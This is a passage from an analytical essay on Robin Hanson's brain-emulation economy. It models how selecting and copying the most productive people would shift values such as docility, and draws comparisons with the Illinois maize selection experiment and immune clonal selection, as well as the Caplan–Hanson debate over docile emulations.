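So far the pool has been a random sample of humanity, but employers would have no reason to scan people at random. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects between a few hundred and a thousand people to be scanned, most of them among the most productive on the planet. He thinks that many people would supply all the variation in values and productivity that the economy needs.

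Suppose someone identifies the 1,000 most productive of 8 billion people without error, all of them agree to be scanned, and productivity follows a bell curve even at the extremes. The least productive of the 1,000 would then be 5.16 standard deviations above the human average.

| Group | Average productivity | Average value score at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity | 0 | 0 |
| The 1,000 people scanned | 5.34 | 1.07 |
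| The most productive of the 1,000 | 6.41 | 1.28 |

Choosing whom to scan moves the average value by about 1.07, and all later competition among the copies adds only about 0.2, so about five-sixths of the shift happens before copying begins.

By Kung's formula, the 1,000 people keep only about 3 per cent of humanity's variance in productivity but 96 per cent of its variance in the value, so they would be almost equally good at their work and would disagree about the value nearly as much as people in general do. Hanson's confidence that 1,000 people would provide enough variety therefore seems right for values weakly linked to productivity, but not for productivity itself.

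Caplan objected at Econlib that arguments from ordinary human behaviour may fail when someone hand-picks a tiny sample to copy. In the calculation, most of the shift does happen at the hand-picking stage. Whether the sample would be as "robot-like" as he suggests depends on ρ, the correlation between docility and productivity. If ρ were 0.8, the 1,000 people would average +4.3 on docility and keep only 38 per cent of humanity's variance in it. If it were 0.2, the group would lean towards docility but still include many stubborn people.

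Nobody could rank 8 billion people without error. Suppose the screening test has a correlation of only 0.5 with true productivity, and is related to the value only through productivity. Choosing whom to scan then moves the average value by 0.53 instead of 1.07. But the people scanned differ a great deal in true productivity, so competition among their copies has more variation to select from and adds about 0.56. The total is 1.10, not far below the 1.28 with perfect screening. Poor screening therefore mostly delays the shift, provided that employers can later measure how well the copies work.

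People also have to agree to be scanned. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the original brain, so scanning would select directly for willingness to accept that. If only the most willing person in every thousand volunteered, the volunteers' average willingness would be about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, whether or not it helped anyone do a job. Some people might volunteer because they are poor or dying, so the shift in any underlying attitude to death would be smaller.

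All the figures for the best of 8 billion rely on the bell curve far beyond the range where anyone has checked it. A survey of 10,000 people would have about one chance in 800 of including anyone above the cut-off of 5.16. Groups that have already been through selection also often don't follow a bell curve. Smerlak and Youssef found that it didn't fit the breeding scores of dairy bulls, the heights or performance ratings of professional basketball players, or the strength with which a set of antibodies bound their target.

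We can always choose a scale on which productivity follows a bell curve, because stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change who is most productive. But this doesn't ensure that the value keeps rising in a straight line with productivity, and that assumption is the main worry. If the relation held up to +3 and then went flat, choosing the top 1,000 would shift the value by 0.6 instead of 1.07, and later competition would add nothing. If it grew steeper at the top, the shift would be larger than the table suggests. The table is therefore best treated as a rough guide to how the shift divides between the two stages.

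### Different jobs, different winners

A single winner takes over only if there is effectively one job. Suppose Ana is the best lawyer in the pool and Ben the best plumber. Ana's clan grows until her copies fill the legal market. After that, another copy of her can find work only as a plumber, and Ben's copies do that better. Her clan stops growing, so the assumption of constant growth rates, which led to a single winner, no longer holds. Both clans survive as long as people need both lawyers and plumbers.

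Hanson's scenario has this feature. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview from before his book came out, he says that the original for a job could be the human best suited to it, and that the wage must be high enough to get two productive emulations to compete for each type of job. If those two came from different clans, each type of job could support at least two clans. Hanson also expects work teams to combine different sources of information and styles of thinking, which would give employers a reason to hire from several clans even within one trade.

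The workforce average is then the sum of each winner's score multiplied by that job's share of employment. The same limit applies as before, because this is still a weighted average of templates, but much more variety can remain. For example, with a pool of 1,000 random people and 20 jobs of equal size, each requiring a skill unrelated to the others, 20 different clans would usually win one job each. If the value has a correlation of 0.2 with every skill, the average shifts by 0.65, as it would with a single job, but the workforce keeps about 92 per cent of humanity's variance in the value.

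A variety of jobs preserves variety among workers, but it doesn't keep the average from shifting unless different jobs reward different values. Suppose half the jobs favour people who respect authority, at ρ = 0.2, and the other half favour people who question it, at ρ = −0.2. The two shifts cancel and the overall average stays at 0, but the two halves of the workforce end up 1.3 standard deviations apart.

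People who do well at one kind of mental work tend to do well at others. The stronger this tendency, the more jobs a single clan can win and the less variety survives. If one template were best at everything, having 20 jobs would preserve no more variety than having one.

### The maize that passed its founders' limit

A population that reproduces sexually can go far beyond its most extreme founder. The best-known example is a selection experiment on maize that Cyril Hopkins began at the University of Illinois in 1896. *Ten Generations of Corn Breeding* (Smith, 1908) describes the method. The researchers analysed 163 ears of a variety called Burr's White, planted the 24 richest in oil on an isolated plot, and then chose seed from the richest ears of each year's crop. They started a second line from the 24 ears richest in protein, and bred two more lines, one for low oil and one for low protein.

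*From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) follows the experiment past its hundredth generation. The table combines the two accounts for the lines selected for higher values, with figures as percentages of the kernel.

| | Founders' average | Range of founder ears | Average after 10 generations | Average after about 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 4.70 | 3.84 to 6.02 | 7.37 | 22.4 |
| Protein | 10.92 | 8.25 to 13.87 | 14.26 | 26.9 |

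If Hopkins could only have made exact copies of the founder ears, the average oil content could never have passed 6.02 per cent. With sexual reproduction, it passed that figure within ten generations, and after 100 it was more than three times as high. By generation 61, the gap between the high-oil and low-oil lines was 34 times the original population's standard error, which here measures the spread among its ears. By generation 100, the high line had risen by about 43 times that spread, whereas the best of a billion draws from a bell curve averages about 6 standard deviations above the mean.

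Much of the explanation is that oil content depends on many genes, and each founder had only some of the versions that raise it. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 places in the genome contributed to the gap between the high and low lines, and none accounted for more than 2 per cent of it. Dudley gives an estimate from generation 90 that there were 69 effective genetic factors and that the favourable version made up 22 per cent of the gene copies in the original maize.

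If the factors were 69 separate genes that plants inherit independently, each plant would have 138 gene copies, two of each gene. An average founder would have the favourable version in about 30 of them. The chance that a given founder had it in all 138 would be less than one in 10⁹⁰, so no search through existing plants could find such an individual. But when two good plants cross, some of their offspring have more favourable versions than either parent. Breeders can select those offspring and cross them again, building up combinations that no founder had.

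Recombination may not be the whole explanation. Dudley discusses new mutations, interactions between genes, and a change of environment. When the researchers began adding nitrogen fertiliser in generation 53, the high-protein line's progress nearly doubled, from 1.4 to 2.6 grams per kilogram per generation. The early results are better evidence for recombination because they came decades before the fertiliser, and ten generations leave little time for useful mutations to arise and spread.

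The downward lines did reach a selection limit, where further selection no longer moves the average, and made no progress after generation 76. By then the low-oil line had almost no oil left, and *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* suggests that the low-protein line had reached the minimum a seed needs to stay viable. Both lines may still have had variation when they stopped, whereas a pool of templates reaches its limit because its variation runs out.

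After generation 48, the researchers had tested for remaining variation by taking part of each line and selecting in the opposite direction. All four lines eventually moved back. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* takes such results as a sign, though not proof, that selection does not easily use up the variation even in a closed breeding population. A workforce of one clan has no such reserve of variation. If employers came to want something different, selection among its copies could not help them until someone took a different template out of storage.

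## Which values would competition reward, and how strongly?

Competition would act most strongly on values that make a person cheaper to copy or more willing to be copied, and it could push some of these close to the most extreme level in the pool. Other values would spread only to the extent that productive people tend to hold them, and research on today's workers suggests that this link is weak. The personality trait most closely tied to job performance has a correlation with it of about 0.2. At that correlation, selecting for performance from a pool of 1,000 people would shift the trait's average by about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

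### Values that win copies directly

Willingness to work for low pay is the clearest case. In Hanson's 1994 essay, the contract lawyer's copies win the work by accepting the lowest wage. The market therefore selects directly on this value, so ρ is close to 1. In a pool of 1,000 random people, the average could shift by nearly 3.24 standard deviations, which is how far the pool's most extreme member is expected to be from the mean.

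A footnote to the essay weakens this slightly, because Hanson means wages per product, not per hour. Suppose Ana drafts four contracts an hour and insists on $8 an hour, while Ben drafts one and would accept $3. Ana's contracts cost $2 each and Ben's cost $3, so Ana wins the work although she demands more per hour. If minimum hourly pay and speed are unrelated and vary by the same proportion across people, willingness to accept low pay has a 0.71 correlation with cheapness per contract, and the expected shift is 2.3 standard deviations. If minimum pay varies three times as much as speed, the correlation is 0.95 and the shift is 3.1.

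The shift could also stop short of the extreme because wages have a floor. Hanson describes two levels at which wages might stop falling. One is the level at which almost no capable person finds further copies worth making. The other is subsistence, where a worker on any lower income would produce too little to earn even that. Suppose wages reach subsistence first, and one person in 100 would accept it. A pool of 1,000 would include about ten such people, with an average willingness of about +2.7. Competition would not favor the most willing of them, so whose clan grows would depend on something else, such as skill.

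Competition would reward willingness to be copied only up to a point. Hanson argues that people who are shy about copying would lose out. People who made copies just because they liked having many would grow in number at first, but they would also lose out in the long run because they would waste money on copies that didn't earn back their cost. He expects selection to favour whatever values bring a lineage the highest long-term return on its investments, including those in copies, skills and leisure. When a middling level of a value is the most profitable, the average moves towards the template closest to that level. In a pool of 1,000, that template could be quite an ordinary person.

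Attitudes to deletion matter because many copies would be gambles. Suppose it costs $1,000 to create a copy and try it in a new line of work, and one copy in ten succeeds and brings in $20,000. A clan that makes 1,000 such copies spends $1 million and can expect to bring in $2 million, but about 900 of the copies fail and are deleted. A clan whose members regard that as 900 deaths would refuse to make them. Hanson suggests some people would regard deletion as not much worse than forgetting what happened at a party after drinking too much, since each failed copy loses only its experiences since the copying. A clan of such people would make the copies, earn the profit and grow.

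The clan as a whole still has to be careful about risk. Hanson suggests that evolution would favour people who value the returns from each short period roughly logarithmically, which means caring about the percentage by which wealth grows or shrinks. An invented bet shows why. In each round, a clan can stake part of its wealth, with a 60 per cent chance of doubling the stake and a 40 per cent chance of losing it.

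| Share of wealth staked each round | Typical long-run result |
|---|---|
| None | No growth |
| 20 per cent | Grows about 2 per cent a round |
| 50 per cent | Shrinks about 3 per cent a round |
| All of it | About 1 chance in 27,000 of surviving 20 rounds |

Competition would therefore reward both indifference to the loss of a single copy and caution about bets that could ruin all the copies at once. Few people alive today have had reason to separate these two attitudes, so researchers have little basis for guessing whether people with one tend to have the other.

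Direct selection for willingness to risk a destructive scan could have lasting effects if the earliest templates keep their lead. Hanson suggests that if scanning were very expensive compared with copying, billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job. He also thinks that many of those people might be cryonics patients, frozen after death in the hope of later revival, if permission to dissect their brains were easier to get. The copies would then tend to hold the values that lead people to sign up for cryonics, whether or not those values made them better at their jobs.

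Hanson thinks the wish to have children would be the hardest value to change. Adults could offer new perspectives more cheaply than children, so children would usually be a poor investment. If the pool of scanned people is fixed, competition could reduce the average wish for children only to the level of the one who minds childlessness least.

### How personality and values go with productivity today

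Some values would spread only because the people who hold them also tend to be more productive. The closest large body of evidence on such values is research on personality, which psychologists usually measure with the Big Five traits: conscientiousness (roughly, self-discipline and orderliness), extraversion, openness to experience, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry).

*Big five personality traits and performance* (2021) combines 54 meta-analyses covering 554,778 people. Conscientiousness correlates with job performance at 0.20, extraversion at 0.14 and neuroticism at −0.15. Across job, academic and other performance, openness correlates at 0.13 and agreeableness at 0.10.

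Correlations with earnings are much weaker. *The Big Five Personality Traits and Earnings* (Alderotti, Rapallini and Traverso, 2022) combined 896 estimates from 63 articles. The average partial correlation was 0.025 for conscientiousness and −0.035 for agreeableness, after the original studies held constant other influences on pay, often including education, intelligence and occupation.

Partial correlations are too narrow for a question about copying. If conscientious people earn more partly because they stayed in school longer, an employer who copies one of them gets the schooling too. For earnings, the table therefore uses the correlations that Alderotti and colleagues estimate for studies without controls for intelligence, education or the worker's job. Each shift is an illustration for a pool of 1,000 random people and equals the correlation multiplied by 3.24.

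| Trait | Correlation with performance | Shift | Correlation with earnings | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.20 | +0.65 | 0.034 | +0.11 |
| Extraversion | 0.14 | +0.45 | 0.024 | +0.08 |
| Openness | 0.13 | +0.42 | 0.063 | +0.20 |
| Agreeableness | 0.10 | +0.32 | −0.028 | −0.09 |
| Neuroticism | −0.15 | −0.49 | −0.065 | −0.21 |

Even at a correlation of 0.20, which produces the largest of these shifts, the most productive of 1,000 people has about a one in four chance of being less conscientious than the average human.

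Agreeableness is associated with better job performance but lower pay. Alderotti and colleagues suggest this may be because agreeable people go into caring jobs, which tend to pay less than average. In Hanson's market, ability brings more copies rather than higher pay, so performance is probably the better guide. An employer choosing a template for a nurse wants someone who nurses well, regardless of what nursing pays today.

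The performance figures depend on how researchers correct for two problems. Ratings of job performance contain errors, which weaken any correlation with a trait. The people in a study may also be unusually alike. If a firm has hired only conscientious applicants, conscientiousness will predict little about which employees do best, though it might predict a lot among people in general. Psychologists call this range restriction and commonly adjust their correlations upwards to allow for it.

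Sackett, Zhang and colleagues showed that researchers had often overcorrected. They had taken the size of the correction from studies that tested job applicants and followed them up later, where the restriction can be severe, and applied it to every study. But about 80 per cent of the studies had tested people already in the job, where the restriction is usually small. Removing such overcorrections and including newer data lowered the estimated correlation between cognitive ability and job performance by 0.20.

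Their revised figures measure how well an imperfect test predicts performance, but selection among templates acts on the trait itself. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80 per cent of the variance in its scores reflects real differences between people, a correlation of 0.20 with the score implies 0.22 with the trait, and the shift for 1,000 templates rises from 0.65 to 0.72. The correlation across all of humanity may be higher still, because most studies leave out people who could never have got the job.

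Accounting for unpublished results lowers the estimate instead. Kepes and McDaniel (2015), in *The Validity of Conscientiousness Is Overestimated in the Prediction of Job Performance*, reanalysed the largest collection of such studies and found that the published correlation was too high by about 0.06, mainly because small effects tend to go unpublished. Subtracting 0.06 from 0.20 would reduce the shift to 0.45. For earnings, the meta-analysis by Alderotti and colleagues found no substantial publication bias, but Vella's (2024), *The relationship between the Big Five personality traits and earnings*, found that correcting for it made the effects substantially smaller.

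Personality traits are also only a rough substitute for values. A conscientious person might be devoted to family, money or revolution. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed a widely used scheme of basic values, including achievement, security, tradition and benevolence. *Personality traits and personal values*, a meta-analysis of 60 studies, found that the Big Five were consistently linked to Schwartz's values, but generally not strongly. A value that is correlated with performance only through conscientiousness would therefore shift much less than conscientiousness. If its correlation with conscientiousness were 0.3, the value would shift by 0.3 × 0.65, or about 0.2.

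Values may also be linked to performance in their own right, and the link seems to depend on the work. Ismail, Karkoulian and Kertechian (2019), in *Which personal values matter most*, compared job categories and found that in some of them, different values went with different outcomes for workers. If that holds generally, the shifts in values across different occupations would partly cancel out.

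The country where the scanning takes place could also affect the pool's values substantially. Suppose 10 per cent of humanity's variance in a value lies between countries and 90 per cent within them. A pool drawn from one country would keep most of that variance, but its starting average would typically differ from the human average by about 0.32 standard deviations (the square root of 0.10). That is half the shift that competition would produce in a pool of 1,000 with a correlation of 0.2.

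### Why these correlations might not carry over

The studies describe people in ordinary jobs, most of whom are not extreme in anything. An employer choosing one template from 1,000 needs to know about the top of the range, where the evidence is mixed. Temple University's *Revisiting the Nature and Strength of the Personality Job Performance Relations* reports that In-Sue Oh and colleagues used machine learning to look for curved relationships and found that extremely high conscientiousness brings no further gain in performance. Multiplying by 3.24 would then overstate the shift. But Vella cites Collischon (2020), who found that conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism affect wages more strongly among the best-paid workers. For those traits, the same calculation would understate the shift.

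The connection also depends on the setting. The review *Personality and job performance* (2025) ranks conscientiousness first among the traits but stresses that traits and situations act together. Alderotti and colleagues found that Australia, Britain and the United States reward conscientiousness and extraversion more than other countries do, and penalise agreeableness more. If correlations differ between existing labour markets, a market of copied workers could easily differ from all of them.

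Copying might make conscientiousness less valuable to employers. James Oswald, a reader of Caplan's post at Econlib, suggested that an employer could switch on an emulated chef, ask for a recipe and switch the chef off. Reliability over months would matter little in such a job, because each task could start with a fresh copy of someone who was rested and keen on the day of the scan. Hanson replied that in many jobs workers learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. Conscientious employees should keep more of their usual advantages in jobs that need more of this learning.

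Employers of emulations would also have better evidence than personality. Sackett and colleagues found that job-specific methods, such as structured interviews and work samples, predict performance better than general measures of ability or personality. An employer who could test copies of every template on the actual job would not need to select for diligence itself, so diligence would spread only to the extent that diligent templates did the job better.

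### Would employers copy "robot-like" people?

Docility could matter more than any of these traits, and Caplan and Hanson argued about it in 2016. Caplan restated his prediction about humble workaholics more carefully, writing that "a large majority" of emulations would probably be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He found some comfort in this, because he thought workers selected so heavily for docility would pose no serious threat to mankind.

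Hanson replied in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He said the two agree on the main premise, that a competitive market would favor whichever people, training and working habits produce the most per minute of a worker's experience, but disagree about how docility correlates with productivity. Hanson argued that the best evidence is the most productive people today, and that those he knows are nothing like robots. While writing his book, he had used dozens of articles on what goes with productivity at work, and none found that robot-like workers or tortured slaves did best in modern jobs. He complained that Caplan had cited no studies that did, and asked him for some.

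Much of the book depends on who is right. Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages, and Caplan judged 80 per cent of the claims he examined to be wrong. By Hanson's count, Caplan disputed 12 of the 19 claims that could fairly be scored, and in six of those objections he assumed that emulations would be robot-like.

In *The Future of Slavery*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson reports that docility belongs to a cluster of passive traits that goes mainly with neuroticism, and to some extent with agreeableness and low openness. For a rough estimate, suppose docility has a correlation of 0.4 with neuroticism, 0.2 with agreeableness and −0.2 with openness, and affects performance only through these traits. With the performance figures in the table above, its correlation with performance would be about −0.07, and the best performer among 1,000 people would be expected to score −0.2 on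 docility. The three starting correlations are invented, but other plausible values would also give a small result, so this estimate doesn't suggest a strong tendency for productive people to be docile.

That doesn't settle the argument, because an employer with all of humanity to choose from needs only one suitable person. Suppose docility and productivity are unrelated and both follow bell curves. Among 8 billion people, about 250,000 are more than 4 standard deviations above average in productivity, and nearly 6,000 of those are also more than 2 above average in docility. Even if the correlation were −0.2, almost 500 people would meet both thresholds, so Caplan is probably right that such people exist.

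An employer who insisted on docility would still give up some productivity. The most productive person in the world would be expected to score about 6.4 on productivity. The most productive person above +2 on docility would be expected to score about 5.8, again assuming no correlation between the two traits. If the bell curve holds at such extremes, insisting on docility makes sense only if the employer values it more than about 0.6 standard deviations of productivity.

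Caplan thinks docility is worth a great deal. He argues at Econlib that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources frightening them into compliance. He says slave owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers" for this reason, and brain emulation would achieve the same result more quickly. This argument concerns profit, whereas most of Hanson's evidence concerns output. If docility saves money on supervision, the market rewards it directly, as it rewards willingness to work for low pay. With wages near subsistence, even a small saving could decide which clan gets the work.

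Hanson replies in *My Caplan Turing Test* that docility could matter so much only if rebellions were frequent and expensive. He also thinks docile people are poorly suited to work that requires creativity, careful thought, initiative or persuading others. If slaves must be either rebellious or extremely docile, he argues, free workers have the advantage in both cases.

The history of slavery gives each of them some support. Hanson's review found that owners relied on pain and close control for tasks such as rowing galleys and picking cotton. In complex jobs, owners tended to allow slaves more discretion and a share of what they earned. He found no data on docility itself, but he reports that buyers in the American South paid more for slaves who came with a guarantee against running away, which suggests that they valued compliance. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected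 that the review was too quick and that some of its statements were wrong and others open to dispute, so it is weak evidence for either side.

Caplan also argues that fear can motivate people who do complex work, provided they can't quit. His example, in a reply at Econlib, is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked under threat of death and quickly produced a bomb. A single case is weak evidence, and it is better evidence that emulations would be slaves than that they would be docile. If fear works on brilliant and independent physicists, an owner has less reason to look for docile emulations.

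According to Caplan, threats worked badly in the past because owners didn't know what each slave could do. An owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill 90 per cent of the workforce. With emulations, the owner could give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve and hold every later copy to that standard. A reader, Peter McCluskey, doubted that owners would be so well informed. Emulations could run much faster than humans, so an owner who checked on them once a day would leave them alone for three or four years of their own time. Over such a period, a worker's initiative and loyalty would be worth more.

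The remaining disagreement is about who chooses the templates. Caplan says humans would decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies wake up in. He expects most people to feel no more sympathy for emulations than for characters in a video game, so self-interest would guide the choice. Hanson replies in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would be destructive, so candidates would have to volunteer unless somebody killed them against their will. Volunteers, he argues, would want to expect decent treatment.

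Hanson develops this in *Imagine A Mars Boom*, which describes companies competing to send 1,000 workers to Mars on one-way trips. Many people on Earth see Martians as aliens and think it would be acceptable to enslave them. But a company that planned to enslave its workers would struggle to attract the best candidates, and Hanson guesses that the Martians would be rich, free and famous.

The need for volunteers offers less protection than the Mars story suggests, because one volunteer is enough. Hanson notes in his post on slavery that, if the law allowed it, copies of a single productive slave could fill every slave job in the economy. He also expects destructive scans of promising young children soon after the first adults, and children could not bargain over how their copies will live. In 1994 he predicted that investors would look for capable people with "pliable" values, since such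 people would be the most likely to repay their loans. If investors made that choice, docility would spread even if it did not increase output.

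## What does the immune system's clonal selection teach about a fixed repertoire?

An immune response begins much as hiring would in Hanson's scenario. From a huge variety of existing cells, the few that suit an infection multiply into many copies, a process called clonal selection. But as those cells multiply, the genes they use to recognise the germ mutate, and the body ends up with cells that suit the infection better than any it had at the start. Only the opening stage resembles competition within a fixed pool of templates, and even that stage relies on far more variety than 1,000 people could supply.

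### Antibodies to molecules the body has never met

An antibody is a protein that binds to a particular foreign molecule, called an antigen. Karl Landsteiner showed that animals can make antibodies even to artificial substances. Evolution couldn't have prepared animals for newly invented chemicals, so many scientists concluded that the antigen itself must determine the antibody's structure.

*Living in a Hostile World* traces this "template" theory to Fritz Breinl and Felix Haurowitz in 1930. The chemist Linus Pauling published the best-known version in 1940. He proposed that part of the antibody's protein chain folds against the surface of the antigen and keeps that shape, as plaster keeps the shape of a mould. One kind of chain could then produce any antibody. Immunologists call such theories instructive, because the antigen determines what the cell makes.

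The theory did not explain why babies have a range of antibodies at birth, or why a second exposure to an antigen produces a faster and stronger response. According to *Without Miracles*, the Danish immunologist Niels Jerne noticed another problem: antibody production speeds up during the first response, which is odd if every antibody has to form against an antigen.

Jerne (1955), in *The Natural-Selection Theory of Antibody Formation*, proposed that the blood already contains antibodies in an enormous variety of shapes. In this theory, an antigen picks up the ones that happen to fit and carries them to cells that make more of the same. The last step was the weak point, because molecular biologists were coming to believe that cells build proteins from genetic instructions and cannot work backwards from a finished protein.

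In 1957 David Talmage and Frank Macfarlane Burnet each avoided this problem by proposing that the antigen selects cells. Burnet directed the Walter and Eliza Hall Institute in Melbourne, whose *clonal selection theory* reproduces a passage in which he recalled realising that Jerne's idea "would make real sense" if each cell made its own pattern of antibody for genetic reasons and multiplied when it met the matching antigen.

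The geneticist Joshua Lederberg worked with Burnet's group that year. Lederberg (1959), in *Genes and Antibodies*, sets out a version of the theory in nine propositions. In outline, the mechanism works like this:

1. As immune cells develop, random genetic changes give them different receptors, which are antibodies that the cell carries on its surface. Each cell has only one kind.
2. If an immature cell meets an antigen that fits its receptor, the cell dies or stops developing. At that stage the antigen is usually one of the body's own molecules.
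3. When a foreign antigen arrives, it binds to the few mature cells with a matching receptor and leaves the others alone.
4. Those cells divide, and their descendants inherit the receptor. A cell that divided twice a day would have about 16,000 descendants after a week.
5. The descendants release antibody in large amounts. Some of them persist after the antigen has gone, so the next response starts with more matching cells.

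In clonal selection, an antigen makes some existing receptors more common without altering any of them. This is sorting in the sense used for templates.

### Testing one cell at a time

Burnet gave a draft of his theory to Gus Nossal, a young researcher at the institute. According to WEHI's *one cell one antibody*, Nossal replied that he couldn't prove it but had "a natty way of disproving it". The theory would be wrong if a single cell made two different antibodies.

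He and Lederberg immunised rats against two strains of Salmonella at the same time. They then isolated single cells from the lymph nodes in tiny droplets, which, according to *Bioinspired genotype–phenotype linkages*, kept each cell together with the antibody it released. Salmonella swim with whip-like flagella, and antibodies against the flagella stop them, so the researchers added the two strains to a droplet one after the other and watched whether the bacteria stopped moving. They reported in 1958 that some cells stopped one strain and some stopped the other, but none stopped both.

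A year after this result, Lederberg wrote that it was not yet possible to choose between instruction and selection, though WEHI presents the result as proof of the theory. It counts against any theory in which a cell makes antibodies to whatever it meets, since these cells had the chance to meet both strains. It is weaker evidence that each cell makes only one antibody because, as Lederberg pointed out, cells with two random antibodies would seldom have the two that the researchers were testing for. If every cell made two unrelated antibodies and 2 per cent of cells were active against each strain, only about one in 100 of the cells that stopped one strain would also stop the other. Melvin Cohn and Edwin Lennox had also found some cells that made two antibodies, in rabbits immunised against two viruses.

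Biology Pages' *Clonal Selection* describes a more telling test by Gordon Ada and Pauline Byrt. They made a Salmonella antigen so radioactive that it would kill any cell that bound it, and mixed it with mouse spleen cells. The surviving cells could barely respond to that antigen, but they responded at full strength to one from a different strain. Treating the cells with a non-radioactive version of the first antigen left the response to it largely intact. So the cells that would have responded to the first antigen were already there and able to bind it, and they were different from those that responded to the other strain. Under an instructive theory, the survivors could have learned to make the missing antibody.

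Dutton (2014), in *In vitro Studies of the Antibody Response*, recalls an experiment on cultured mouse spleen cells that supported the same conclusion. Red blood cells from two foreign species caused different populations of the spleen cells to multiply.

### The second stage, where new variation appears

Burnet's original theory came close to describing a fixed pool. He thought random changes created the variety of immune cells only around birth, after which the animal had a stable set of clones for life and could not replace any that died out.

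Lederberg disagreed, though he admitted that his arguments were not decisive. One was based on tolerance, in which an animal that meets a foreign antigen early enough in life does not react against it, apparently because the matching cells have gone. But experiments had shown that an adult animal can regain the ability to react once the antigen disappears. New matching cells must therefore have arisen, so the variety was not fixed at birth.

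Later research supported Lederberg on this point. Bone marrow keeps producing new antibody-forming cells throughout adult life, and each cell assembles its antibody genes by joining segments of DNA, partly at random. *How does the immune system learn to distinguish between good and evil?* explains that a genome cannot hold a separate gene for each of the billions of different antibodies in one person, but it can hold a few hundred segments that combine in a vast number of ways.

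Antibody genes go through a second round of mutation during the immune response itself. Lederberg had expected cells to stop mutating once they matured, so that a successful clone could grow without losing its match. Immunologists call this second round somatic hypermutation, and they usually put its rate at about one DNA letter in 1,000 per cell division, roughly a million times the ordinary rate. Most of the changes are useless or harmful, but a few make the receptor bind more tightly. Cells with those changes capture more antigen and get more help to survive and divide, and their descendants mutate again. Over several weeks, the average strength of binding can rise a hundredfold or more, a process called affinity maturation.

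So much mutation does harm. Lederberg considered a mild case in which one daughter chromosome mutates per ten cell divisions. After ten generations, about 600 of 1,000 chromosomes would still be of the original type, and the rest would include 100 new types. Hypermutation is far faster. The parts of the antibody genes that shape the binding site total about 700 letters, so each division brings about 0.7 changes per cell. Without selection, only about one cell in 1,000 would have an unaltered binding region after ten divisions. The response improves only because selection keeps removing the cells that have got worse.

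Affinity maturation is therefore more like the Illinois maize than Johannsen's beans. Anyone who cites the immune system to show that competition among copied people would produce better and better workers is relying on this second stage, which a fixed pool doesn't have.

### Comparing immune cells with scanned people

The first stage is the fairer comparison, but it works partly because the starting variety is so large. Lederberg cites rough figures suggesting that between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 lymph node cells were making antibody to a given protein four days after an injection. Matching cells were probably rarer at the start, since they may have multiplied during those four days. The table shows what such frequencies would mean for two pool sizes, if members were drawn at random.

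| How common a match is | Chance that a pool of 1,000 contains one | Expected matches in a pool of a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1,000 |

An animal with only 1,000 kinds of receptor would be defenceless against most infections. An economy with 1,000 templates would manage much better, because people can learn new jobs, whereas a receptor either fits or doesn't. But the table does apply to combinations of values. About one person in 10,000 scores above +1 on each of five unrelated values, so a random pool of 1,000 would probably contain no such person. Pool size therefore affects whether the pool includes a particular kind of person much more than it affects how far the average of a single value can move.

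Immune receptors also arise without regard to which germs are around, so some of them fit germs that don't exist yet. Employers, by contrast, would choose templates for the work they wanted done at the time of scanning. Suppose they scanned the 1,000 most productive people in the world, and the economy later needed a skill that had a correlation of −0.5 with the old kind of productivity. If the two traits are jointly normal, the best person in the pool would be expected to score only about 0.15 standard deviations above the human average on the new skill, compared with 3.24 for the best of 1,000 people picked at random. If the new skill were unrelated to the old one, the two pools would do equally well.

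Lederberg noted that on Burnet's theory each clone of cells would have to stay fairly large, or chance deaths might wipe it out. A stored scan can't die out this way as long as someone keeps the file, even if nobody has run a copy for years.

The analogy is weakest on the traits that spread along with the selected one. An antigen selects a cell for its receptor, and the cell is otherwise much like its neighbours, so little else about the immune system changes when the cell's clone grows. Copying Ana spreads all her other traits too, so immunology has no real counterpart to the question of which values spread alongside productivity.

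The body's removal of self-reactive cells looks like a model for screening templates, since employers or governments might refuse to copy people they considered dangerous. *Transplant Tolerance, Not Only Clonal Deletion* describes an observation about cattle that helped lead Burnet to the idea of this removal. Non-identical twin calves often share a placenta, and their blood mixes before birth. Each twin then carries some of the other's red blood cells for life without attacking them. The immune system treats whatever is present early enough as "self", even if it came from another animal.

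The immune system screens each cell by testing it directly against the molecules it might attack. Nobody could test a person that directly, because someone may behave well in every test and still act differently in a situation the testers didn't foresee, or may deliberately hide a grudge. However, a fixed pool of scanned people would need screening only once, whereas the body has to keep screening because new cells keep arising. If the screening missed a dangerous scanned person, every copy of that person would share the same fault.

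Screening also reduces variety. The immunologist Donald Forsdyke observes in his notes on Lederberg's paper that deleting self-reactive cells leaves holes in the repertoire, which germs could exploit by evolving to resemble their host. Similarly, if governments rejected the most rebellious tenth of candidates, the average rebelliousness of the rest would fall by only about 0.2 standard deviations, but the workforce might contain nobody willing to refuse a bad order.

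### Does selection create anything?

Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether selection can create traits or only spread them. George Price, whose equation separates changes in the proportions of types from changes within them, wanted a theory that covered every kind of selection. *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics* (Frank, 1995) quotes the opening of his essay "The Nature of Selection", published posthumously the same year. Price's examples there include impure crystals dissolving while pure ones grow, and firms rising and falling. Another comes from archaeology. Stones, pottery and teeth last longer than other remains, so they make up a growing share of what is left over thousands of years, although this kind of selection never produces a new tooth.

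Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, use Price's term for such cases, subset selection. In their example, a wolverine kills the slowest reindeer in a herd, which raises the average speed although no reindeer runs any faster. Each round leaves less variation, and eventually the process stops. They contrast this with generative selection, in which the survivors reproduce and their offspring differ from them because of mutation and recombination. That process can go on indefinitely.

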